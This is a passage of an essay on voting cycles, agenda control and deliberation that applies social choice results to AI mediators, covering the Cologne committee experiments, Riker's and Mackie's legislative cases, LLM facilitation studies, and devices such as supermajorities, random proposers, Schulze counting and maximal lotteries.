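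The third premise also holds that cycles are rare because nobody knows exactly what everyone wants. The Cologne committees had this information, since a proposer could click on any point to see what it would pay each member, and voters saw the same figures for both options. They still chose mostly central points. Proposers didn't fully exploit their position either. A member who got to propose after someone else gained between 51 and 160 tokens on average, out of a possible 1,000, but when the same member got to propose twice in a row, the second turn added only about 10.

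An AI mediator might not show the same restraint. A system that always offers its highest-ranked proposal among those likely to pass might leave nothing for the worst-off member, unless its scoring rule included fairness. Some of the stability in these committees came from the people making the proposals, so a group that hands that job to an AI could lose that stability.

The Cologne committees had some structure, since only one member could propose at a time, but that member was chosen at random and not at anyone's discretion. Their decisions stayed near the centre but never settled.

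### Whether procedure moves the result

Palfrey (2014), in *Experiments in Political Economy*, argues that laboratory work provided the first non-circumstantial evidence that institutions matter in committees. Real legislatures differ in their members as well as their rules, so it is hard to tell which explains a difference in their decisions. An experimenter can change one rule while keeping everyone's preferences the same.

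The effect of a rule can depend on whether members talk. In *Experiments on the Core*, McKelvey and Ordeshook (1981) found that when discussion was open, the existence of a stable point was not enough to explain what committees chose. In 1984 they tested procedural rules, including voting on one issue at a time, and found that the rules had less influence on the outcome when members could talk freely. This is consistent with the earlier example, in which Ben and Cal could try to get around the one-issue rule by trading votes.

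In 1986, Wilson compared a forward agenda, in which the status quo comes up for a vote first, with a backward agenda, in which it comes up last. Outcomes were not chaotic under either, even though the forward agenda lacks the protection of a final vote on the status quo.

So the laboratory evidence supports Shepsle's claim that procedure can affect decisions, but not the coherence case's claim that groups need a controlled agenda to avoid chaos. The evidence comes mainly from small committees of students whose ideal points the experimenters assigned. People who care about an asylum policy or a local school may be less willing to stop when the result seems fair enough.

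### Cycles in legislatures

Historical cases are harder to judge, because nobody can observe what legislators would have done in votes that never took place. Riker claimed to have found cycles behind several important American decisions. One concerned a 1956 bill to give states federal money for building schools. Representative Adam Clayton Powell proposed an amendment to withhold the money from segregated schools. The House adopted the amendment and then rejected the amended bill.

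Riker interpreted this as a cycle in which one majority preferred the amended bill to the original, another preferred no bill to the amended one, and a third would have preferred the original bill to no bill. The House voted on only the first two choices, so Riker had to infer the third majority from what he believed about the members' preferences. If he was wrong about a modest number of members, there was no cycle.

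Gerry Mackie made this kind of objection to all of Riker's cases in *Democracy Defended* (2003). He re-examined the evidence and argued that every supposed cycle depended on false assumptions about what the people involved wanted. If Mackie is right, Riker's cases give no reason to think that cycles are common. They don't show that cycles are rare either, because a legislature seldom votes on every pair of options, so a cycle can go undetected.

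Other researchers have found evidence on both sides. Browne and Hamm concluded in 1996 that the French National Assembly went through a cycle in the early stages of its 1951 electoral reform. Also in 1996, Stratmann looked for cycles in federal spending in American congressional districts from 1985 to 1990. If majorities kept replacing one another, the districts should have taken turns to win, and their totals over six years should have evened out. Stratmann found that the totals varied more than the amounts in any single year. That counts against regular turn-taking, but the test is fairly weak, because the differences between totals would have grown over the years even if each year's winners were unrelated to the last year's.

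### Cycles in elections and polls

Ranked ballots give better evidence because they let researchers compare every pair of candidates. In 2014 Adrian Van Deemen reviewed the published studies and counted 25 cycles in 265 elections, or 9.4%. This rate may be too high, since researchers are more likely to write a paper about an election with a cycle than one without.

Studies that don't start from published paradoxes find lower rates of cycles in large electorates. Tideman and Plassmann extracted 883 three-candidate contests from 84 real elections with ranked ballots, and 0.7% of them had a cycle. They found cycles in 0.4% of similar contests constructed from American election surveys. If voters ranked three candidates at random, Wilson gives the rate as 5.6% for three voters, rising to about 9% as the number of voters grows.

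Small groups lack a Condorcet winner more often than large ones. Andrew Myers, who runs a website for ranked votes on any topic, analysed 10,354 non-political polls. About 17% of those with at least ten voters had no Condorcet winner, compared with about 2% of those with at least 100. Chance matters more when there are few voters, because one or two people can tip a majority. Groups that use an AI mediator are often closer in size to these small polls than to a national election. The Habermas Machine's groups usually had five members.

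None of these counts tests McKelvey's theorem directly. The theorem concerns every option that somebody could propose, whereas an election has a short list of candidates, and parties have often removed the others beforehand. The counts do show that when people vote on a few real options, one usually beats each of the others.

### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

Deliberation might reduce cycles even if it doesn't bring people to agree. The idea depends on single-peaked preferences, the condition behind Black's median voter theorem. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be put in a single order in which every voter likes options less the further they lie, in either direction, from that voter's favourite. Voters can have different favourites as long as they share the order.

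Take the three sites for a park and the rankings that formed a cycle:

| | Before discussion | After agreeing on the order A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| Voter 2 | B, C, A | B, C, A |
| Voter 3 | C, A, B | C, B, A |

Suppose the voters talk and agree that distance from the town centre is what matters. Site A is the closest, B is in between and C is the furthest out. Voter 3 still wants the park as far out as possible, but now sees that B is further out than A and so ranks B above A. B then beats both A and C by two votes to one, which ends the cycle even though all three voters have kept their first choices.

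John Dryzek and Christian List made this argument in *Social Choice Theory and Deliberative Democracy* (2003). They thought deliberation could lead people to identify a shared dimension, agree on where the options lie along it, and then work out their own preferences in those terms. List calls such agreement about the nature of a dispute "meta-agreement", to distinguish it from agreement about what to do.

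However, the choice of dimension decides the winner. Suppose the discussion had centred on cost, with B the cheapest site, C in between and A the most expensive. Voter 1, who likes A best, would then rank C above B, and C would win. A third dimension that put A in the middle would make A the winner. A mediator that tells the group "this is really a question of cost" could therefore settle the result without controlling the options, the order, the bundles or when the discussion ends. This can happen unintentionally, since any summary of a debate has to describe what the debate is about.

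### Evidence from deliberative polls

List, Luskin, Fishkin and McLean (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, tested the idea with data from deliberative polls. In these polls, researchers survey a sample of the public, give participants balanced briefing material, bring them together for moderated discussions and sessions with experts, and survey them again.

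List and colleagues measured the largest share of participants whose rankings fitted a single order of the options. For the park sites, the share is two-thirds before the discussion and 100% after it. With three options, the share is always at least two-thirds. A ranking fits an order unless it puts the order's middle option last, and at least one of the three options is ranked last by no more than a third of the participants, so an order with that option in the middle fits at least two-thirds of them. A share of 70% would therefore mean that a group had hardly any shared structure.

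The share rose after deliberation, especially on issues that the public had thought little about and among people who seemed to have deliberated effectively. Agreement about what to do didn't generally increase, so it doesn't explain the rise.

A before-and-after comparison can't show which part of the event had the effect. In New Haven, Connecticut, Farrar, Fishkin and colleagues had half the participants discuss an airport expansion first, while the other half started with the sharing of tax revenue between towns. Comparing the halves midway let them separate the effect of the discussion from that of the briefing material and everything else. The effect was much larger for revenue sharing, an obscure issue, than for the airport, which people already had strong views about. A mediator might therefore help least where conflict is greatest, which is also where committees' decisions moved the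 most in Cologne.

A group doesn't need to reach 100% to benefit. Suppose that each voter has a probability s of holding a ranking that fits the order, and is otherwise equally likely to hold any ranking of the same kind. With three voters and three options, the probability of a cycle is

3s²(1 − s)/8.

The chance of a cycle is 5.6% when s is two-thirds, as it is for random rankings, and 3.0% when s is 90%. Raising s reduces the chance more in larger groups. If s is 80%, each voter has a 60% chance of preferring the middle option to either one of the others, so in a large group the middle option almost certainly wins. But real voters don't draw their rankings independently, and a close three-way split can still produce a cycle even when nearly everyone shares an order.

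### When a little deliberation makes things worse

Soroush Rafiee Rad and Olivier Roy tested the theory with a computer model in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and Coherent Aggregation* (2021). When one simulated participant announces a ranking, the others move their own rankings towards it. How far they move depends on how much weight they give their own opinions.

In many of the simulations, deliberation brought the group closer to a structure that prevents cycles. This structure is slightly looser than single-peakedness because it lets people be indifferent between several favourites. But when participants were strongly attached to their own opinions, deliberation tended to create new cycles.

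A small example shows how a little persuasion can create a cycle that more persuasion would remove. Three voters rank the sites A-B-C, B-C-A and A-C-B, so A beats both of the others. The second voter then persuades the third to put C above A. The third ranking becomes C-A-B, and the group now has a cycle. If the third voter also puts B above A, the cycle disappears and B wins.

The model leaves out much of real discussion. Its participants exchange rankings but never give reasons, so they can't discover that they have been arguing about distance when they should have been arguing about cost. The model is weak evidence of how often deliberation backfires, but it refutes the claim that rational discussion always reduces the risk of a cycle. It also raises a problem for a mediator that ends a discussion early, because people may have changed their rankings just enough to create a cycle.

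### Many options written by AI

Cycles might seem inevitable when a language model can write thousands of drafts. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) studied this question in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* because developers train models on people's choices between answers. Most such training gives every answer a score, and no set of scores can represent a majority cycle, since each answer in the cycle would need a higher score than the next.

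With three answers, about 6% of the possible ways to divide people among the six rankings produce a cycle. As the number of answers grows, the probability rises quickly. If at least three people rank n answers at random, the probability of a cycle somewhere among them is at least

1 − c₁e^(−c₂n),

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants. It therefore approaches 1 exponentially fast.

Liu and colleagues prove that this also holds when some answers are better than others. They give each answer a weight within fixed limits, and each person builds a ranking by repeatedly drawing one of the remaining answers with probability proportional to its weight.

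The chance of a Condorcet winner also falls towards zero under these conditions, though more slowly. For three people it is roughly proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of answers, so four times as many answers make a winner about half as likely. The chance falls towards zero even if one answer is a clear favourite. If the favourite has ten times the weight of every other answer, each person prefers it to a given rival with a probability of 10/11, and the chance that at least two people out of three prefer the rival is 2.3%. But with 100 rivals, the favourite will on average lose to more than two of them.

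A cycle among some of the drafts doesn't always matter. Liu and colleagues give an example with four answers in which three form a cycle, but majorities of 53%, 52% and 51% prefer the fourth to each of them. The fourth is a Condorcet winner, so the group can adopt it and ignore the cycle. If a cycle is among three wordings of the same compromise, the group loses little whichever it picks.

The larger problem with applying the theorem is that it assumes knowing how somebody ranks 99 drafts reveals almost nothing about where they will put the next one, apart from its general quality. Real people have reasons for their rankings, and those reasons also apply to new drafts. If the town were deciding only its parks budget, a program could offer every amount from $0 to $10 million in steps of $1,000, and Cal's ideal of $2 million would beat the other 10,000 options.

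With two issues, more options can do harm: adding (3.5,1) to a choice between (2,2) and (3,3) creates the town's original cycle. A longer list also makes it more likely that a majority will prefer another option to whichever one the town picks. Still, how the voters' preferences relate to one another matters most, and the number of options comes second.

A mediator's drafts also depend on what it looks for. A mediator that looks for statements with broad support will write many similar compromises, which the group's members may see as differing on a single dimension. A mediator that looks for drafts that would beat the current text could find one every round in the town, even if it wrote only one draft per round. The third premise of the coherence case is therefore more plausible for a mediator that searches for winning rivals than for one that merely writes a lot. The designers can choose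 what the mediator looks for without giving it control of the agenda.

### What language-model facilitators changed

If AI facilitation helped people see a dispute in the same terms, it might reduce cycles in the way Dryzek and List describe. Experiments with live groups have so far tested simpler effects.

In *Bringing Everyone to the Table*, Alsobay, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,475 people to 281 groups that had to choose one of three fictional cities for a sporting event. One city was clearly the best on all the facts, but the researchers gave each member a selection of the facts that made a different city look better. Groups could identify the best city only by pooling what their members knew. Some groups had no help, some saw a message encouraging them to share information, some had a human facilitator, and some had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, which posted a message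 every 90 seconds.

The AI facilitator got groups to share more information, mainly by drawing out the least active members. But neither it nor the human facilitator had a significant effect on which city the groups chose. A facilitator may therefore improve a discussion without changing members' judgments enough to change which option the majority prefers.

The charity experiments in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation* resemble the town's problem more closely. In two studies with 879 participants, groups of three discussed for five minutes how to divide money among three charities, and each member then gave their preferred division. Dividing a fixed sum three ways involves two independent choices, because the third share is whatever remains. So three people with different ideals will usually have no stable division, just as Ann, Ben and Cal have no stable budget.

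Even so, the groups came close to agreement. After the first discussion, the median group scored 91 on a consensus scale from 0 to 100. That left little room for improvement, and facilitation didn't significantly raise consensus in the study that compared it with unaided discussion. Most participants still preferred a facilitator. Many said it made the discussion more inclusive, although members' shares of the conversation were no more equal than before.

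The high scores don't prove that such groups are stable under majority rule. The researchers had promised groups more influence over the real donations if they agreed, so members had a reason to compromise. Members also didn't vote on rival divisions, so the experiment couldn't have revealed a cycle. To find out whether a facilitator reduces cycles, researchers would need members to rank the same options before and after discussion, with and without the facilitator. The models were fairly small ones from 2025, and newer ones may be better at finding the question that divides a group.

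The facilitators affected where the money went, even though they had no power to choose the options or end the discussion. Under one strategy, the average share for the Global Fund for Women was 5.5 percentage points lower than in groups without a facilitator, and under another it was 3.8 points lower. The transcripts suggest that this happened when facilitators summarised the discussion. By repeating a division that one member had proposed, even an unusual one, they made it look like a natural starting point to everybody else.

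## The least agenda structure that will do

A group can protect itself from cycles without giving anyone control of the agenda. It can require more votes for a change, choose proposers by lot, count ballots by a method that handles cycles, or make its mediator draft by a published formula. Each device leaves the mediator much less discretion than it would have under the coherence case, but each also favours somebody and leaves something open.

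### Requiring more votes

Greenberg (1979), in *Consistent Majority Rules over Compact Sets of Alternatives*, worked out how large a majority a group must require if it wants to be sure of a stable option. Suppose n people vote on m issues, and a change needs d votes. Some option is then safe from every change, whatever the voters' preferences, if and only if

d > n × m/(m + 1).

The options must form a continuous range, as budgets do, and a voter who likes two budgets equally must like any mixture of them at least as much. For a list of T separate options, d must exceed n × (T − 1)/T.

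The reasoning is the same as for the village's three projects. If every step in the cycle of A, B and C needed more than two-thirds of the vote, at least one voter would have to support all three steps, which no consistent voter does.

The town has two issues and three voters, so a change needs more than two votes, which means all three. Requiring unanimity ends the cycle, but it makes every budget in the triangle between the three ideal points stable, because any change would move the budget further from someone's ideal. The triangle includes (2,2) and (3,3), but also Ann's ideal of (0,0) and Ben's of (6,2). The town would leave (7,7), which all three dislike, but otherwise it would mostly keep whatever budget it started with. A Habermas Machine group of five would need four votes if it had two or three issues and unanimity if it had four or more.

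A stable option is also not much use to a group that can't reach it. Fiorina and Shepsle distinguish equilibria that retain a group once it arrives from those that attract it from elsewhere. They give an example with four voters and five options, in which a change needs three votes:

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Voter 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes best | A | B | C | D |
| Second | B | C | D | A |
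| Third | E | E | E | E |
| Fourth | C | D | A | B |
| Likes least | D | A | B | C |

A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, and D beats A, all by three votes to one. E ties with each of them, two to two. If the group starts at E, it stays there, but if it starts anywhere else, it can cycle forever, because E never gets the three votes it needs to replace another option. By Greenberg's formula for separate options, this group would have to require unanimity to rule out cycles.

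Large groups may need less agenda structure. Coggins and Perali (1998), in *Sixty-Four Percent Majority Rule in Ducal Venice*, describe a result that Andrew Caplin and Barry Nalebuff published in 1988. Under certain conditions, a majority of about 64% is enough to prevent cycles and produce a single winner, however many issues there are. Roughly, the conditions require people's ideal points to become denser towards one centre of opinion instead of forming separate clusters. Coggins and Perali found that Venice's procedure for electing its doge, which dates from 1268, used a threshold that matches Caplin and Nalebuff's formula.

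The result doesn't help the town, because two votes out of three are 67%, so a 64% rule would let the original cycle continue. Three people with different ideals are in effect three camps, and most groups that use an AI mediator are too small for their opinions to form a smooth distribution.

Supermajority rules favour people who like the status quo if the group can keep it, but they can favour people with strong views if the group has to choose something new. Kwiek (2012), in *Repeated Voting with Complete Information*, studies a committee that votes repeatedly on two options until one has enough support, with delay making everyone worse off. The median voter decides the outcome under simple majority rule, but a more extreme voter does under a supermajority rule. A mediator that kept a group in session until 80% agreed might therefore produce a less central result than one that accepted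 a bare majority.

### Drawing the proposer by lot

A group can also keep simple majority rule and choose proposers by lottery, so that nobody controls who proposes. *Voting with Random Proposers* (Gersbach and Valkanova, 2024, revised August 2026) analyses such a procedure with a fixed number of rounds. In each round, the member drawn proposes an alternative to the previous winner, and everybody votes. Only the winner of the last round takes effect.

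Suppose a large town is setting its parks budget, which is currently zero. Its residents' ideal budgets are spread evenly between $0 and $10 million, and each resident's loss is the square of the distance between the result and their ideal. There are two rounds, and the lottery first picks somebody who wants to spend nothing.

Even the resident who most wants to spend nothing does better by proposing the median, $5 million, than by proposing nothing. If the budget is still zero in the last round, the next proposer can get any amount up to $10 million, because at least half the town would accept it. The result would then be whatever a randomly chosen resident wanted, and the first proposer's average loss would be 33.3. If the first proposer offers $5 million, it passes, nothing can beat it in the last round, and the loss is 25 for certain.

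Gersbach and Valkanova prove that two rounds are enough to reach the Condorcet winner when the mean and the median are close enough together, or when either the status quo or the first proposer's ideal is not extreme. In a town where the mean and median are further apart, some people at one end may prefer to gamble on their own ideal. Another option can then beat the Condorcet winner only if every proposer before the last comes from that end, which never holds more than half the voters. The chance of five such proposers in a row is at most one in 32, so with six rounds the Condorcet winner wins more than 96.8% of the time.

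The proof requires the distribution of ideals to be public and not too lopsided in certain ways. It also assumes a population so large that nobody proposes twice and nobody learns anything useful from a single vote. An AI mediator could help make the distribution public by surveying the members and publishing the results, without proposing anything itself. Gersbach and Valkanova expect the procedure to work approximately in large finite groups but haven't proved it.

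More importantly, the result covers only one issue with single-peaked preferences. Gersbach and Valkanova leave cycles to future research, and the two-budget town shows why the extension is hard. Suppose (2,2) is in force when the last round begins. These are the best proposals each voter could pass:

| Who proposes last | Best proposal that can pass | Total spending |
|---|---|---|
| Ann | About (2.2,0.7) or (0.7,2.2) | $2.9 million |
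| Ben | About (4.8,3.2) | $8.0 million |
| Cal | About (3.2,4.8) | $8.0 million |

The lottery is fair to all three beforehand, but whoever is drawn last has a large effect on the budget. If the proposer may change only one issue, nothing can beat (2,2), and it no longer matters who is drawn last. The town could therefore combine random proposers with the issue-by-issue rule, as long as its issues are not linked.

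### Choosing a winner from inside a cycle

The Habermas Machine and Habermolt already use a counting rule that can pick a winner from a cycle, the Schulze method.

Another rule, the maximal lottery, gives each option a probability and then draws the winner. Let M(x,y) be the number of voters who prefer x to y, minus the number who prefer y to x. If p(x) is the probability of choosing x, the lottery is maximal when

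Σ p(x) M(x,y) ≥ 0 for every option y,

where the sum runs over all the options x. This means that, whichever rival y somebody names, the drawn option has on average at least as many supporters against it as opponents.

In the earlier example with seven voters, A beats B by 5 to 2, B beats C by 5 to 2, and C beats A by 4 to 3. The Schulze method always picks A. The maximal lottery picks A and C with probability 3/7 each and B with probability 1/7. B has a small chance because it loses heavily to A, while C loses heavily only to B, which is rarely picked. When the three majorities in a cycle are equal, the lottery picks each option with probability 1/3.

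In *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025) propose the rule for training language models, but a group could use it to count votes. They point out that it always picks a Condorcet winner if there is one. Adding near-copies of an option also leaves the other options' chances unchanged, so a mediator couldn't improve an option's chances by writing it 20 times.

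With the Schulze method, anyone can repeat the count and get the same answer. The lottery spreads the chances more evenly, but the group has to trust the draw and agree not to repeat it. A public source of random numbers would be better than letting the mediator make the draw.

The outcome under both rules depends on which options are listed. Suppose the town's list contains only the status quo of (2,2) and a proposal of (3,3), which wins with the votes of Ben and Cal. If Ann can add (3.5,1), she recreates the original cycle, and a tie-break by lot gives (2,2) one chance in three. Ann prefers (2,2) to (3.5,1) and prefers both to (3,3), so she gains from adding (3.5,1) even though it isn't her first choice.

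A rule that protects the status quo would help her even more. Markus Schulze's *The Schulze Method of Voting* (2018) includes a version for groups that require a supermajority to replace the status quo. To win, an option must get the required votes in a direct comparison with the status quo and rank above it in the ordinary Schulze count. These conditions are meant to protect the status quo from accidental majorities and stop it from cycling. In the town's three-way tie, no option ranks above (2,2), so it stays in force and Ann gets exactly what she wanted.

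The protection is still useful when the mediator writes the list. In the earlier example, a mediator offered the town four budgets that all favoured parks, and (3.5,1.5) won even though a majority preferred (2,2). If the ballot had included (2,2) under Schulze's conditions, none of the four could have replaced it.

If everyone had to submit proposals by the same deadline, and the mediator kept them secret until then, Ann would have to guess what the others would propose in order to create a useful cycle. This would make the trick harder, though not impossible.

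### Drafting by a stated rule

Counting rules work on finished texts, so they can't correct a bias in how a model wrote them. In *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs*, Blair and Larson (2026) argue that asking a model to write something fair and then holding a vote can "cede a new form of agenda control to the LLM". They instead apply an explicit fairness rule while the model is writing.

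A base model suggests a few possible next words. For each member, another copy of the model that has read the member's opinion estimates how likely that person would be to continue the text in each way. Multiplying these probabilities along a complete statement gives the member's score for it. Blair and Larson illustrate this with one person who favours solar power and another who favours nuclear power:

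| Statement | Solar supporter's score | Nuclear supporter's score |
|---|---|---|
| Invest in clean energy with a diverse portfolio | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Invest in clean energy, prioritising solar | 0.49 | 0.14 |
| Go nuclear | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Wait and see | 0.10 | 0.10 |

One of their rules picks the statement that scores highest with whoever likes it least. Here that is the diverse portfolio, whose lower score is 0.56.

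Their other rule produces a lottery over statements, with probabilities that make the product of the members' average scores as large as possible. If three of five members value only statement X and the other two value only statement Y, the lottery picks X 60% of the time and Y 40% of the time, whereas a majority vote would always pick X. Blair and Larson prove that such a lottery always lies in the "core", which means that a coalition given a share of the probability equal to its share of the members couldn't use it to make one of its own members better off without making another worse off. Unlike the first rule, which favours the least satisfied member, this one gives minorities a chance that reflects their numbers.

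Blair and Larson tested the first rule on three questions from the Habermas Machine data. They measured how surprising each statement was to the model that stood in for the least satisfied member, so lower scores are better. Their best search method averaged 2.87, compared with 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts and 15.69 for the Habermas Machine's own statements. This comparison favors the new method because it searched for statements that scored low on this same measure, and because the Habermas Machine's statements came from a different model. A similar score had a positive but fairly low correlation with 42 people's actual ratings.

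A stated rule stops the mediator from deciding what "fair" means, but the base model still determines which words are available. The core guarantee covers only the statements the model provides. Blair and Larson prove that narrowing this set can make the result worse by any factor if the narrowing removes the statements everyone values most. They have no guarantee for the rule that produces a single statement and recommend treating the output as material for discussion instead of a binding decision.

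### What the devices leave open

| Device | Cycles | Endless revision | Package that fits together | Discretion that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue-by-issue rule | Stops them if issues are separate and preferences on each are single-peaked | Can continue when issues are linked | Can fail | Who defines the issues |
| Fixed number of rounds | Cuts them short | Stops it | No protection | Who proposes, especially last |
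| Supermajority | Stops them if the threshold is high enough | Makes changes rarer but sets no end | Only at very high thresholds, if projects are voted on separately | Who proposes |
| Random proposers | Open question with several issues | Stops it after the last round | Only if every proposal is a workable package | None for the mediator, some for the members drawn |
| Schulze method or maximal lottery | Picks a result despite them | Stops it if the list is closed | Only if the list contains workable packages | Who writes the list |
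| Drafting by a stated rule | No votes that could cycle | Stops it when the draft is complete | No protection | Who chooses the models |

A few devices combined can prevent all three failures, though no single one can. Any member may submit a complete package by a deadline, and the mediator may submit drafts on the same terms. A program or a person checks each package's arithmetic and legality, and the status quo is also on the ballot. A counting rule chosen beforehand determines the winner, a lottery breaks ties, and the group can't reopen the decision until a set date. The procedure can't cycle or continue indefinitely before that date, and the parts of the winning package will be consistent as far as the check can detect. Nobody has to judge which proposals deserve a vote or when discussion should end.

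The mediator can still be valuable under this procedure. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal each submit their ideal budget. All three budgets lose to the status quo of (2,2), so nothing changes. If the mediator suggests (3,3), that budget beats the status quo and all three ideals. Ben and Cal gain from the suggestion because they might not have thought of it, but Ann can answer with her own proposal.

With thousands of proposals, the group would also need a rule for making a shortlist. It could require each proposal to have a certain number of signatures, or put a random sample on the ballot. Signatures favour well-organised members, and a random sample may leave out the best proposal. But neither method requires the mediator to decide which proposals deserve attention.

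### Disagreement about the rules

All these devices depend on the group being able to agree on one. Riker (1980), in *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions*, described institutions as "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". People want rules that lead to outcomes they like, so if they disagree about outcomes, they will probably disagree about rules too. A majority that dislikes a stable result can try to change the rule that keeps it in place.

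The town's rules about what counts as an issue show how this could happen. Suppose the voters know where each rule leads:

| What each proposal may change | Resulting budget | Distance from Ann, Ben and Cal |
|---|---|---|
| Parks or buses | (2,2) | 2.83, 4.00, 4.00 |
| The total or the gap | (4,4) | 5.66, 2.83, 2.83 |
| Growth or transfers that favour parks | (3.6,1.2) | 3.79, 2.53, 5.06 |

Ben and Cal prefer the second rule to the first, Ann and Ben prefer the third to the second, and Ann and Cal prefer the first to the third. Each rule would stop the town from cycling among budgets, but the town could cycle among the rules instead.

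Changing the voting rule is only one way to upset a result. Fiorina and Shepsle add that people who lose may invent new options, remove existing ones, change how others think about the issue, take the decision to another venue or leave the group. Members of an AI-mediated group could do much the same by asking for a different model, rewording the question or moving to another platform.

Shepsle and Weingast accepted that rules can be unstable but gave three reasons to expect less cycling among rules than among policies. The first is that groups rarely choose their rules by simple majority. If the town required unanimity to change its definition of an issue, it would keep whichever of the three rules it started with, because every switch hurts somebody. This answers Riker's objection but gives a lasting advantage to whoever benefits from the starting rule.

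Their second reason is that people who challenge the rules and fail may face retaliation from those in power, so they try less often. This is less persuasive for a group with an AI mediator, which could draft new rules in seconds. Most groups also wouldn't want members to fear punishment for suggesting changes. A group could discourage constant challenges more fairly by requiring several members to sponsor each change.

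The third is that there is often a clear fallback, and the group in effect votes on it last even if no formal rule requires this. At the American Constitutional Convention, the fallback was the existing Articles of Confederation. For most groups, it would be carrying on without the mediator. If that meant keeping the budget at (2,2), the town would reject the third rule, since Ann and Cal prefer (2,2) to (3.6,1.2). It could still adopt the second. A fallback therefore rules out some of the mediator's possible powers, but the remaining choices could still form a cycle.

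### Rules that a majority can ignore

Shepsle later questioned another assumption of his 1979 theory, that people follow the rules. In *The Rules of the Game* (2016), he argues that self-governing groups can't fully commit to their procedures because no outsider enforces them.

One of his examples comes from the US Senate in 1977. Two senators had submitted hundreds of amendments to a natural gas bill and held it up for 13 days. Under the rules, the presiding officer could reject a defective amendment only after a senator objected to it. Vice President Mondale, who was presiding, agreed to reject defective amendments without waiting for an objection. Each time he did, the majority leader, Robert Byrd, called up the next amendment before anyone could appeal. The Senate changed the formal rule two years later.

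In 1890, minority-party members of the House of Representatives refused to answer when the clerk called their names, so that too few members would count as present for a quorum. Speaker Reed had them counted anyway, and the House added this practice to its rules a few weeks later. Shepsle doesn't think such cases make rules meaningless. Small, occasional violations may even help a rule survive, because people can deal with an awkward case without replacing the rule.

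Software would make some violations harder. A program that ends voting after three rounds won't allow a fourth, even if a majority wants one. But whoever can edit the program can change the limit, and a language model that interprets an ambiguous rule has a role like Mondale's. A group can limit this power by leaving the counting to a simple program and letting members appeal the mediator's interpretations. A majority would decide the appeals, so the rules would still depend on enough members wanting to keep them.

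### Choosing before anyone knows who will gain

The timing of the group's choice of rules matters. In 1962 James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock argued that people can agree on a voting rule more easily when they don't know how it will affect them. *A model and the behavioral implications of the calculus of consent* describes this "veil of uncertainty" with a simple model. Members know the probability that they will support a future proposal, but not which proposals they will support. If they all face the same probabilities and costs, they all want the same rule.

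Suppose five people expect to vote on many proposals, and each is equally likely to support or oppose any of them, independently of the other four people. Under simple majority rule, each person can expect to get their way 69% of the time. This falls to 62.5% if a change needs four votes and to 53% if it needs all five. So everyone prefers simple majority rule. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* (2025) proves this more generally, for rules that treat all members alike and under which extra support never hurts a proposal.

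The agreement can disappear once people know what is coming. *Centralization and Stability in Formal Constitutions* also shows that, with more than three members, a majority may sometimes want to abandon majority rule. Its proof uses a pattern like this one:

| | Members 1, 2 and 3 | Members 4 and 5 | Result by simple majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposal X | Only Member 1 in favour | Both in favour | Passes 3 to 2 |
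| Proposal Y | Only Member 2 in favour | Both in favour | Passes 3 to 2 |
| Proposal Z | Only Member 3 in favour | Both in favour | Passes 3 to 2 |

Members 1, 2 and 3 are each outvoted on two of the three proposals. If a change needed four votes, all three proposals would fail, and each of these members would get their way on two proposals instead of one. So if they can see the proposals in advance, they could use their majority to replace majority rule with the four-vote requirement.

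Choosing the rules before the proposals appear therefore helps only if people can't predict who will gain from them. Ann, Ben and Cal already know one another's ideal budgets and where each definition of the issues leads, so they would disagree about the rules before anyone had proposed a budget. They would find it easier to agree on rules for the next 20 decisions, most of them on subjects that haven't come up yet.

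An AI mediator could remove this uncertainty. If it has read everybody's opinions and can predict their votes, it can also predict who would do best under each rule. A group should therefore settle the mediator's rules before it collects any opinions, and avoid asking it to forecast how much each member would gain from those rules.

Uncertainty also makes bad rules harder to replace. Shepsle suggests that many senators kept the high threshold for ending debate because they expected to need it themselves one day. People may also reject a change that they know would benefit most of them, because they don't know who would lose. A group that gives its mediator too much power at the start may find it hard to take back, so a sensible precaution would be to have that power expire on a set date unless the members renew it.

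The mediator shouldn't have sole control over the list of possible rules either. In the town, the second rule would beat the first, the third would beat the second, and the first would beat the third, so a mediator that chose which two to offer could choose the winner. If members can add rules to the list, they can put all three on it and settle the cycle by drawing lots. Somebody would dislike the resulting rule, but the mediator would not have chosen it.
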